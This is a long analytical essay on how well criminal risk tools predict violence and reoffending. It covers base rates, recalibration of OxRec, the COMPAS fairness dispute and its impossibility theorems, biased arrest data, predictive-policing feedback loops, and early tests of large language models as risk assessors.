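Prediction is much better over short periods. *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment* reviews checklists for adolescents in institutions. One checklist, which has staff look for six signs, including irritability, verbal threats and attacks on objects, had an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 84 percent and a specificity of 89 percent. A nurse who hears a patient threaten someone has far better evidence about the next day than a judge has about the next two years. But attacks are also rarer on any given day than over two years. If one patient in a hundred attacks someone on a given day, about 7 percent of this checklist's alerts will be right.

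### Moving a tool to a new place

Deployers often buy tools built elsewhere. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested OxRec, a tool built from Swedish records, on 1,770 people who had left prison for the Thames Valley area. Within two years, 43 percent had a recorded violent reoffence, compared with 21 percent in the Swedish data. The actual risk was two to three times what the tool predicted.

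Official reoffending rates in the two countries are similar, so the English were not necessarily more violent. Beaudry and colleagues attribute the gap to how they counted reoffending. The Swedish records included only convictions, while the English ones also included people whom the police merely suspected. After the researchers recalibrated the tool to match the local rate, the average predicted risk was accurate. The AUC was 0.71, about the same as for other tools.

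With a threshold of 40 percent, 56 percent of the people OxRec flagged in England reoffended violently by this broad definition. That is high for a violence tool, mostly because the base rate was high. If the tool kept the same sensitivity (77 percent) and specificity (54 percent) in a place where 5 percent of people reoffended, 8 percent of those it flagged would reoffend.

Using a tool where the base rate is lower is worse for the people it scores, because it overstates everyone's risk. The PSA has this problem in the places that Wang and colleagues cite, where violent reoffending is far rarer than in its training data. Suppose the base rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and a given score is equally strong evidence in both places. A defendant whose score meant a 30 percent risk in the training data then has a risk of about 4 percent, but the judge sees the same flag. Researchers who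 checked only the AUC would miss the problem, because the tool would still rank people in the same order.

Recalibration would fix this, but collecting the data takes a long time where violence is rare. Beaudry and colleagues cite guidelines that call for at least 100 recorded outcomes in a validation study. A county that released 1,000 defendants a year and recorded a violent arrest for 1 percent of them would need ten years to reach 100. By then its policing, laws and population might all have changed.

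Base rates also fall over time for the same person. In *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, Yukhnenko, Blackwood and colleagues (2025) followed 59,676 people in Sweden, 7 percent of whom committed a violent offence. The longer someone went without offending, the less likely they were to start again. A model that used only facts from the day of sentencing was well calibrated at first, but later substantially overestimated risk at every level. A probation officer who relies on a two-year-old score may therefore be supervising someone whose risk has mostly gone.

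### False alarms in schools

Some US schools use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to possible threats or self-harm. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework.

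Officials treated one alert in three as genuine, a far higher share than the lower rows of the table would suggest. But the share that correctly predicted violence must be lower, perhaps much lower. The software also flags other kinds of trouble, including self-harm, which is much more common among teenagers than serious violence. Officials also judged only whether an alert deserved attention, because they couldn't know whether the pupil would have hurt anyone.

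### Would stronger AI do better?

Several older results suggest that better algorithms help little. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with untrained volunteers. According to Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020), 400 people read short descriptions of defendants, each listing seven risk factors, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. The volunteers and COMPAS both got roughly two-thirds of cases right. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reused the data, police had re-arrested 47 percent of the 1,000 defendants, so always answering "no" would have been right 53 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS with a simple formula based on two facts (*AgenticSimLaw*, 2026).

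Other data give similar numbers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that a statistical model correctly predicted re-arrest in 67 percent of 1,983 selected Pennsylvania cases. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews the wider literature and finds mixed evidence on whether machine learning beats older methods of predicting crime.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, such as school grades and eviction, for more than 4,000 US families when the child was 15. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best entries explained only about 20 percent of the variation in two outcomes and about 5 percent in the other four, and were only slightly better than a simple model that used four facts. None of the outcomes was a crime, but they depend on some of the same features of a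 person's life as crime does.

Researchers have since tried large language models, which can read material that older tools can't use. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven of these models transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to assess the risk of re-arrest. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional machine-learning model on 91 administrative facts about each of 4,000 cases. GPT-5 outperformed the conventional model, although it hadn't been trained specifically to predict arrests.

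This is the best evidence so far that newer AI can raise the limit on predictive accuracy, but 113 cases is a small test. A tool that got 70 percent of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between 62 and 78 percent. GPT-5 also had transcripts, which include what a prisoner says about his crime and his plans, while the rival model had only administrative data. GPT-5's advantage may come from the transcripts as much as from its intelligence. The reasons it gave did not reliably explain its predictions, so a prisoner who challenged those reasons might be disputing something that had no effect on his score.

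In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), researchers gave gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, only the table of facts about defendants that they already had, hoping its general knowledge would help. Its predictions explained nothing about reoffending that the table didn't already explain. The model tended to rely on past arrests and convictions, which often predict reoffending but did not in this group.

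Language models may also be consistent without being accurate. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, the models agreed with each other more than human experts did when rating invented cases, and they gave higher risk scores. Invented cases have no real outcomes, so nobody can check whether the experts or the models were more accurate. But a court that replaced experts with these models and kept its old threshold would flag more people.

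### Errors that more data cannot remove

A model can be wrong because it has learned badly from its data, or because the facts it has don't settle what will happen. If p is a person's true chance of reoffending given the facts in the model, then

mean squared error = average of (score − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

More cases or a better algorithm can bring scores closer to p, but they can't reduce p(1 − p). Suppose 1,000 people have identical records and 300 of them will reoffend. The best possible model gives each of them a risk of 30 percent, and its mean squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A million more cases with the same facts would not lower that error.

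New facts might reduce the error. If an interview could divide the 1,000 into one half with a 10 percent risk and another with a 50 percent risk, the error would fall to 0.17. The parole transcripts may have helped GPT-5 in this way. Better records would also help. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* notes that slow courts sometimes send people back to prison for crimes they committed before their first term, which look like reoffending. Sivak and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the date of the offence.

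Other facts do not yet exist when the judge decides. Yukhnenko and colleagues found that the risk of violence changes after events such as an assault on the person, a head injury or a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and a score can't include these events before they happen. Updating the model every month with such events only slightly improved its ranking of people by risk of violence, from 0.73 to 0.75 on a scale like the AUC. So either most of the remaining uncertainty comes from things that no register records, or much of it is chance.

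Whether an offence leads to arrest also depends partly on luck. If a quarter of offences lead to arrest, someone who knew who would commit an offence would still be wrong three times out of four when predicting that those people would be arrested. Low accuracy in predicting arrests therefore doesn't prove that offending is equally hard to predict.

Nobody knows how much of the error is permanent. The many results near 0.7 come mostly from tools with similar inputs, such as age and criminal record, so they may reflect the limits of those inputs more than the limits of prediction. But a model's success on other problems is weak evidence of how accurate it could become here. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores*, point out that most tests of language models use questions with a definite answer, so they can't measure how well a model expresses uncertainty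 when the inputs don't determine the outcome.

### The case for weak predictions

Defenders of these tools can accept all the arithmetic and still reasonably reply that a deployer often needs to choose among people, and that a weak ranking is better than none. With a base rate of 2 percent, the 70-percent tool flags 31 percent of people, including 70 percent of future offenders. A probation service with treatment places for 31 percent of its caseload would therefore reach more than twice as many future offenders by following the tool as by drawing lots. Most of the people treated would never have offended, but if the treatment does them no harm, the main cost is financial. Beaudry and colleagues defend OxRec's false positives on similar grounds. The argument doesn't carry over to jail, because jail harms the people held there.

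Low scores can also help people get released. In the 2012 meta-analysis, a median of 91 percent of the people violence tools rated as low risk did not offend violently. This figure also depends on the base rate. Of the people OxRec cleared in England, 24 percent had a recorded violent reoffence within two years. Where violence is rare, nearly everyone is safe to release, so a low score adds little reassurance. Our 70-percent tool is more useful at a base rate of 20 percent, where the people it clears have a risk of just under 10 percent.

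The alternative to a weak prediction tool is usually a person's unaided judgement, which is often weaker. Laqueur and Copus describe seventy years of research in which statistical methods outperformed clinicians. Dressel and Farid's volunteers seemed to be an exception, but they were told after each case whether they had been right, and parole boards and judges seldom find out so quickly. Route Fifty describes a 2020 follow-up in which algorithms beat people who had more information about each defendant but no feedback.

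In an earlier study of parole in New York, Laqueur and Copus used an algorithm to estimate the risk of people who had come before the board. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) reports that they concluded the board was keeping many low-risk people in prison beyond their minimum sentence and may have been releasing some high-risk people. They proposed using the algorithm to find problems in the parole system, not to decide who goes free. Finding such problems requires good estimates for groups of prisoners, but not knowledge of what a particular prisoner will do.

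## Can one score be fair to groups with different recorded rates?

A tool's errors may fall more heavily on one group than on another. The dispute over COMPAS was about whether that makes a tool unfair. In their Broward County study, Angwin and colleagues, who worked for the news organisation ProPublica, counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag. Mayson gives their figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
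|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

COMPAS was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but it more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated the risk of white ones. Angwin and colleagues reported that criminal records did not explain the difference. When they compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and similar later arrests, COMPAS was still 45 percent more likely to flag the Black defendants.

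Northpointe replied that a flag implied the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. About 60 percent of flagged defendants in each group had a new arrest. The share was, if anything, slightly higher for Black defendants, so by this measure COMPAS was a little lenient towards them. Statisticians call equality on this measure predictive parity.

### Why both sides could be right

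Northpointe looked at the people COMPAS had flagged and counted how many had a new arrest. ProPublica looked at the people with no new arrest and counted how many COMPAS had flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how a single formula connects the two:

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. The share of the group that the tool flags correctly is p × (1 − FNR). Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of false alarms per correct flag, gives the share of the group that the tool flags wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − p gives the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flags.

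Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 40 percent in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by making another measure unequal. If the tool wrongly flagged 280 people in group B and still correctly flagged 180, both groups would have a false positive rate of 40 percent. Flags would then be correct 60 percent of the time in group A but only 39 percent in group B. The developer could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 17 percent and keep the PPV at 60 percent, but the tool would miss 74 percent of group A's future arrests.

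In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so there had to be some gap in error rates at any threshold where a flag was equally predictive for both groups. Critics of ProPublica thought its threshold was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at a higher one. The formula requires a gap in only one of the two error rates. COMPAS had gaps in both because Black defendants had higher scores on average and ProPublica applied the same threshold to everyone.

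ProPublica's base rates are too high because it left out people it could not follow for two full years unless they had already been arrested again. Matias Barenstein reported this error in 2019. In a sample of corrected data in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, the rates were 42 percent for Black people and 29 percent for everyone else, so the gap between groups remains.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem that applies to risk scores before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score among people who will have a new arrest is the same in both groups, and the average score among people who won't is also the same in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

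The reason is fairly simple. Let x be the average score of people who will have a new arrest and y the average score of people who won't. A calibrated score averages out to the base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to

p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

If x and y are the same in both groups, this can hold for two different values of p only when prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0).

### Should error rates be equal?

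A deployer usually can't have every kind of equality, so it has to choose. Chouldechova gives a reason to care about false positives when a flag brings a penalty. Suppose every flagged defendant spends an extra year in jail. Among defendants who would have had no new arrest, the average difference in jail time between Black and white defendants is then one year multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. That is about two and a half months with ProPublica's figures.

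Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues think equal error rates are a poor goal. A group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group as well as on how the tool treats each person. If police arrested another 300 harmless people from group A and the tool cleared them all, the group's false positive rate would fall from 40 to 25 percent. The 200 people whom the tool wrongly flagged would be no better off, and 300 others would have been arrested needlessly.

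These researchers prefer a single threshold, so that two people with the same risk get the same treatment. Equal false positive rates would usually require a different threshold for each race. Mayson reports the researchers' estimate from the Broward data that equalising false positive rates, without detaining more people, would increase violent crime by 7 percent, and that about 17 percent of the people detained would be low-risk defendants.

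Mayson adds that equal error rates don't mean equal harm. If the tool misses 40 percent of future arrests in both groups, it misses 200 in group A and 120 in group B. Most violence is between people of the same race, so if the arrests were for violence, more of the victims would probably also be in group A.

A group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group, which is a good reason not to make equal rates the target. But the gap in these rates still reflects a real burden, since COMPAS flagged nearly half of the Black defendants who had no new arrest. The case for a single threshold also depends on the score measuring the right thing. Alan and Ben were equally likely to offend, but the court acted against only Ben because it applied a single threshold to the risk of arrest.

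### What if the recorded rates are wrong?

If white defendants in Broward County reoffended as often as Black defendants but police caught fewer of them, the true base rates would be equal and the impossibility results would no longer apply. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, found that even then the gaps in error rates would probably grow.

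The researchers assumed that police made no wrongful arrests and, for simplicity, caught every Black reoffender. They then supposed that 12 percent of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would raise their reoffending rate from 39 to 51 percent. Counting these hidden reoffenders could not shrink the gaps in both false positive and false negative rates. The false positive gap would shrink only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than about 23 percent of them, and the false negative gap would shrink only if it had flagged more than about 52 percent.

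White defendants may have reoffended as often as Black defendants, with more of their offenses going unrecorded. If COMPAS had flagged 40 percent of the white defendants whose reoffending was missed, for example, counting them as reoffenders would lower the white false positive rate from 23.5 to about 19 percent, further below the Black rate of 44.9 percent. The white false negative rate would rise from 47.7 to about 51 percent, compared with 28 percent for Black defendants. If the two groups did reoffend equally often, COMPAS was wrong to give white defendants lower scores on average, and Northpointe's defenders could not attribute the gaps in error rates to different base rates.

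The evidence that COMPAS is calibrated is also fragile. If 7 percent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS could fail a standard calibration test no matter how they were spread across the scores. It would fail another test with just 20 hidden reoffenders if they all had a score of 8, where the recorded rates for the two groups already differed most. The second example is a worst case, and failing the test would mean only that the data showed a difference between the groups, which might be small.

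Hidden offending could also make a fair tool look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate the risk that white offenders would reoffend. If police had missed 6.9 percent of white reoffenders, or 1,001 people, that could explain the whole discrepancy. A state that corrected the apparent bias might lower white people's scores relative to Black people's without justification.

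The calculations can't establish the number of hidden reoffenders. It is plausible that white people have more hidden offending for drug crimes, but the 16-state study found that police were less likely to make an arrest for violence when the offender was Black. If that also held in Broward County, correcting the violence figures would widen the gap in base rates. The COMPAS data combine all kinds of arrests, so the overall direction of the bias is uncertain.

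### Does fairness reduce accuracy?

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* challenges estimates like the 7 percent increase in violent crime by pointing to bias in arrest data. Researchers usually measure the harm from a fairness rule by how much worse it makes the model at predicting re-arrest. If arrests are biased against Black people, a model can get worse at predicting arrests while predicting crime just as well or even better. An adjustment that exactly cancelled the bias would not reduce safety.

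That logic is sound, but the article's evidence is weaker. Its gap of 12 to 19 percent between Black people and otherwise similar people comes from three methods of estimating the effect of race on COMPAS scores. One gives extra weight to people whose characteristics are underrepresented in their racial group, to make the groups comparable. Another matches Black people with similar people of other races. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into similar sets and compares races within each set.

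All three methods can isolate the effect of race only if the data include everything else that affects the score and differs between the groups. The article reports controlling for criminal history, but its list of variables includes no past arrests or convictions. It does include sex, year of birth, marital status and whether the person was in jail. A difference in criminal records could therefore account for some or all of the gap.

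The outcome in the dataset appears to be COMPAS's own score, not the recorded recidivism the article describes, so the gap is not direct evidence of bias in arrests. The data also combine COMPAS's separate scales for missed court dates, reoffending and violence.

Researchers have also found that ordinary AI models amplify the bias in their data. In the COMPAS data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labeled high risk, and a model trained on those data labeled them high risk at 2.66 times the rate of others. Converting probabilities into yes-or-no labels could produce much of this increase. If everyone in one group had a 60 percent chance of being high risk and everyone in another had a 40 percent chance, a model with a threshold of 50 percent would flag the whole first group and nobody in the second.

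To test how fairness affects accuracy, the researchers first adjusted a model so that it rated Black people and others low risk at nearly the same rate. Accuracy on the original outcome fell from 76 to 53 percent for Black people and from 82 to 78 percent for others. The researchers then compared the predictions with records of who had a new arrest within two years. The adjusted model had equalized the rates by rating almost everyone low risk, including 607 of 621 Black people and 614 of 623 others. It flagged only 20 of the 441 people who had a new arrest, compared with 210 before the adjustment.

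The adjusted model missed 171 of the 179 people in the non-Black group who had a new arrest, and bias against Black people in arrests doesn't explain those misses.

A second adjustment, meant to equalise error rates, supports the article's argument better. Accuracy on the original outcome fell from 74 to 69 percent for Black people and rose from 80 to 82 percent for others. On actual re-arrests, the article's counts imply that accuracy barely changed for either group. But the adjusted model flagged fewer people, so it wrongly flagged 39 instead of 141 but missed 261 future arrests instead of 151. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs the two errors. False positive rates on re-arrest were still unequal, at 7.5 percent for Black people and 2.7 percent for others.

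The article also points out that when several models are equally accurate, a developer may be able to choose one that treats groups more equally. This is a good reason to look for such models, even if arrests aren't biased. However, choosing one can't remove the gaps that follow from different base rates.

The article has not shown that a fairness rule would cause no extra crime, and the size of any increase is uncertain. The rule adjusts scores by the amount needed to equalise the two groups, which would match the amount by which arrests misstate offending only by luck. The article accepts that an adjustment could go too far or not far enough. If police arrest Black people less often for violence they commit, as in the 16-state data, lowering their scores would make the predictions worse. The estimate of 7 percent more violent crime is therefore harder to dismiss than a similar estimate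 for drug arrests would be.

### Predictions from an unequal past

Mayson thinks that adjusting the algorithm is the wrong response to unequal scores. A tool projects patterns in past events into the future. If the event it predicts happened more often to Black people in the past, an accurate tool will predict it more often for them. A judge who relies on experience has the same problem, although it is harder to see.

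Mayson distinguishes two causes of unequal records. Police may arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, or one group may commit more of a certain crime because of segregation, poverty and lack of opportunity. When Mayson was a public defender in New Orleans, police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time. Three past arrests were weak evidence about a Black man there, but a sign of serious trouble for a white man. A tool that ignored race would treat the two records as equal and overrate the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. Taking race into account could make the tool fairer and more accurate.

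That works when arrests are misleading as an input. If the target itself is distorted, Mayson would stop predicting it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* agrees with her that "any arrest" is a bad target, but proposes adjusting the predictions instead. Her position is more convincing when the size of the bias is unknown, because any adjustment would then be based on a guess. In practice, though, judges still have to decide whom to release, and Mayson's objection also applies to their unaided predictions.

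If the records are accurate and offending does differ between groups, she would keep the predictions and change how officials respond to them. They could, for example, offer people with high scores support instead of jailing them. Chouldechova likewise limits her analysis of harm to cases where a flag leads to a penalty, because in other cases it may lead to a benefit. If flagged defendants got a free ride to court, then among defendants who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would get more free rides than white defendants. But support can become a penalty if it includes compulsory meetings and a court can jail someone for missing one.

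## What happens when predictions shape the data they are later trained on?

To test a prediction properly, a court would need to know what a defendant would have done if nobody had acted on his score. But courts do act on scores, which creates a feedback loop because their actions affect what later appears in the records. Developers use those records to check the tool and sometimes to retrain it, and courts use them to calculate the same person's next score.

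The loop can distort the evidence in four ways, depending on what the court does with someone like the New Jersey burglary suspect, who scored 5 out of 6.

| What the court does | What happens next | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Releases him with frequent drug tests | Officials notice wrongs they would miss in someone they watched less | A correct prediction, even if he behaved no worse than other people |
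| Jails him for a few weeks, and he loses his job | He becomes more likely to offend | A correct prediction, which the court helped to bring about |
| Sends reminders and arranges lifts to court | He turns up and stays out of trouble | A false alarm, although the help worked |
| Jails him until his trial | Nobody can see what he would have done | No outcome at all |

All four can affect the same set of records, and they don't all push the error in the same direction.

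### Patrols that follow their own records

Police patrols show the effect of extra watching most clearly. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two neighbourhoods and one officer. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. The other neighbourhood can't gain a ball that day, because nobody is looking for crime there.

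The aim is to send 60 percent of patrols to a neighbourhood with 60 percent of the crime. The model fails to do this even under the favourable assumption that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates and start with one ball each, the split of patrols between them settles at random, with every split equally likely. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11 percent chance in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols.

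In a simplified example, a police force makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them between areas A and B in proportion to the crimes it discovered in each the month before. Patrols find a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent in B.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
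| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

The split in month 2 matches these crime rates exactly. But B then has both a 10 percent higher crime rate and 10 percent more patrols than A, so the force finds 21 percent more crimes there. It treats the whole difference as a difference in crime, and the ratio between the areas grows by another 10 percent every month.

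This force discards records older than a month, which speeds up the process. In an urn that keeps every record, B still gets all the patrols eventually, but this may take a very long time. If A and B start with equal numbers of records, A's total has to grow about 58-fold before B gets 60 percent of the patrols, and more than three billion-fold before B gets 90 percent. The mathematical result therefore shows which way a city's patrols will drift, but how far they drift in a few years depends on the size of the gap in crime rates and how quickly the software discards old data.

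Ensign and colleagues found a remedy that requires no change to the software. The force leaves some discovered crimes out of the data, and it leaves out a larger fraction in areas that get more patrols. With two areas, the force keeps each record from A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and each record from B with a probability equal to A's share. In month 10 it would keep about 70 percent of A's 30 records and 30 percent of B's 77, or 21 and 23. That is close to the true ratio of 10 to 11, so the next month's patrols would return to roughly 476 and 524. Dividing each area's discoveries by its number of patrols has the same effect.

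The remedy corrects for where officers patrol, but not for which offences they make arrests for. If officers in Ben's neighbourhood make arrests for things that officers in Alan's ignore, the records will still overstate crime in Ben's neighbourhood relative to Alan's, even after the adjustment. The remedy also requires at least a few patrols everywhere, since no adjustment can recover crimes in a place that officers never visit.

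Most police data also include crimes that residents report. These reports don't depend on where the software sends officers, so they weaken the loop, sometimes a great deal. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reports and discoveries count equally and the crime rates are 10 percent in area A and 11 percent in area B, A ends up with 46.4 percent of patrols instead of the correct 47.6, which hardly matters. With rates of 10 and 30 percent, A gets about 18 percent instead of 25. The distortion is therefore worst when crime rates differ substantially between areas, which is also when a force has the most to gain from predicting crime.

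### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model on data from Oakland, California. The region with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and the next had 379, but estimates of drug use implied that the first should get only 56.7 percent of the patrols split between the two. When the model used only police discoveries, it eventually sent all the patrols to the first region. With the correction, that region's share settled around 56.7 percent.

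The data came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's 2010 drug-crime reports, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. They compared the results with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. The Markup (2021) reports that the software would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions.

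The simulation didn't direct any real patrols, and about 65 percent of the incidents were for drug possession, where the records depend heavily on police choices. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the loop doesn't depend on the study's estimates of drug use. If police find additional crime in the places the algorithm picks, it will pick those places more often, even if the original data were representative. That is right, but the claim that the patrols would be disproportionate does depend on the estimates. Lum's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG, 2016) says the study shows how such software may amplify bias, which is a fair summary of what a simulation can show.

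In Los Angeles, officers did follow the maps. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from an experiment in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. They didn't know whether the boxes had been picked by an algorithm, as happened on randomly chosen days, or by a police analyst, as happened on the others.

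The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). But police made far more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes than inside the analysts'. The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for that division's smaller number of algorithm days.

| Division | Arrests, analysts' boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
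|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also had two to three times as many reported crimes, so the extra arrests are what we would expect if the algorithm was better at finding crime. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol, but the random assignment of maps makes their experiment stronger evidence of what happened on the street than a simulation would be.

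The study by Brantingham and colleagues is weaker evidence about feedback. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so a drug arrest in a box on the map did not attract more patrols to it. The study compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had biases of their own. The force also switched between the two maps from day to day, so any distortion that built up over the months would have affected both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. There were also few arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, Black people made up 70 percent of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76 percent in the algorithm's. The difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real increase of that size. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for software that used arrests or discretionary crimes.

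*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) follows the loop for longer, using Baltimore's recorded crimes from 2019 to simulate 300 days of patrols. It also compares PredPol with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping, one using the past month's crimes and the other using at least a year's. Each simulated officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, and detected crimes helped determine where officers went the next day. The simulation was run in eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, the presence or absence of reports from residents, and either all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

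Under PredPol, policing relative to crime became more unequal across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the short-memory map and in three with the long-memory map. PredPol still had the most equal distribution on average in six of the eight settings, because its distribution was more equal at the start. A city might therefore choose PredPol after a month-long test but choose differently if it looked years ahead.

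Racial gaps did not always grow. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used only assaults, but towards white ones in most settings when it used all crimes. A gap narrowed when patrols drifted away from the group that had started with more of them, though it might have reopened in the other direction in a longer simulation. Real crime patterns also shifted during the 300 days, so the amplification was intermittent instead of growing steadily as in the urn.

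The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and assumes that residents everywhere report 40 percent of them. It therefore can't show how biased Baltimore's records already were. It also assumes that patrols don't deter crime, which is disputed. In Los Angeles, patrols using the algorithm's maps were associated with an average 7.4 percent drop in crime. However, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that found no evidence that such tools prevent crime.

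### From places to people

None of these studies involved scoring individual people. Ensign and colleagues believe that tools for predicting reoffending may have some of the same problems, but they didn't test this. The urn model also fits people less well than places.

A police force has a fixed number of patrols, so sending more to one neighbourhood leaves fewer for others, whereas a court can give a high score to any number of defendants. Patrol software may recalculate its forecasts every day from new records, while the PSA uses the same scoring formula year after year. With a fixed formula, the feedback loop runs through a person's own history, when extra monitoring leads to an arrest and the arrest raises their next score. If the developer also retrains the tool, one person's extra arrests can raise the scores of similar people.

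The remedy is also harder to apply. A police force can count its patrols in each area, but it probably has no record of how often officers drove past Ben's house. Probation offices are better placed because they know how often they tested each person. One study in APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* compared 291 people ordered by courts to take drug tests before trial with 748 similar people who were not. The tested group was half as likely to complete supervision and more likely to face new charges, including drug charges. More frequent testing was also associated with more arrests. Courts may have ordered tests for people with worse drug problems, although the researchers tried to adjust for this. But if testing caused even part of the difference, a tool trained on these records would overestimate how much riskier the tested group was.

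*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) uses an urn model to represent one person whom officials score repeatedly. The person starts with a 50 percent chance of a high-risk label. A high-risk label at the first assessment raises that chance to 67 percent for the second, and a low-risk label lowers it to 33 percent. After two high-risk labels the chance is 75 percent, and after two low-risk labels it is 25 percent. Each later label changes the chance less, because it is a smaller part of a longer history. Two identical people can therefore end up with very different records because of luck in their first few encounters with the courts.

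In Laufer's simulations, a bias too small for an ordinary validation study to detect could grow into a visible gap between groups after repeated decisions. Validation studies miss this because they usually take one score and check for arrests over the next year or two. But the model assumes that each high-risk label makes the next one more likely, so it can't be used to measure how strong that effect is in real life. It also treats old and recent events alike, as Laufer acknowledges, whereas the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives more weight to recent missed court dates. Most people also offend less as they get older, which counteracts the effect of earlier labels.

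### Does jail make people riskier?

The size of the effect depends largely on what punishment does to people. A 2025 study by DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, as summarised by APPR, compared people held in jail before trial for more than seven days with people held for a day or less. The longer stay raised the odds of missing court or being arrested by roughly 50 percent, and the odds of conviction by 36 percent. If 20 percent of a group would have missed court or had a new arrest after a short stay, 50 percent higher odds would raise that to about 27 percent.

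Judges tend to hold the people who worry them most, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure or that stayed constant over time. Other research avoids much of this problem by comparing defendants who happened to get a strict bail judge with those who happened to get a lenient one. In that research, detention had no net effect on future crime. Two opposite effects could have offset each other, since people can't commit crimes outside while they are in jail but may commit more after they leave. Detention made convictions more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and it made formal employment less likely.

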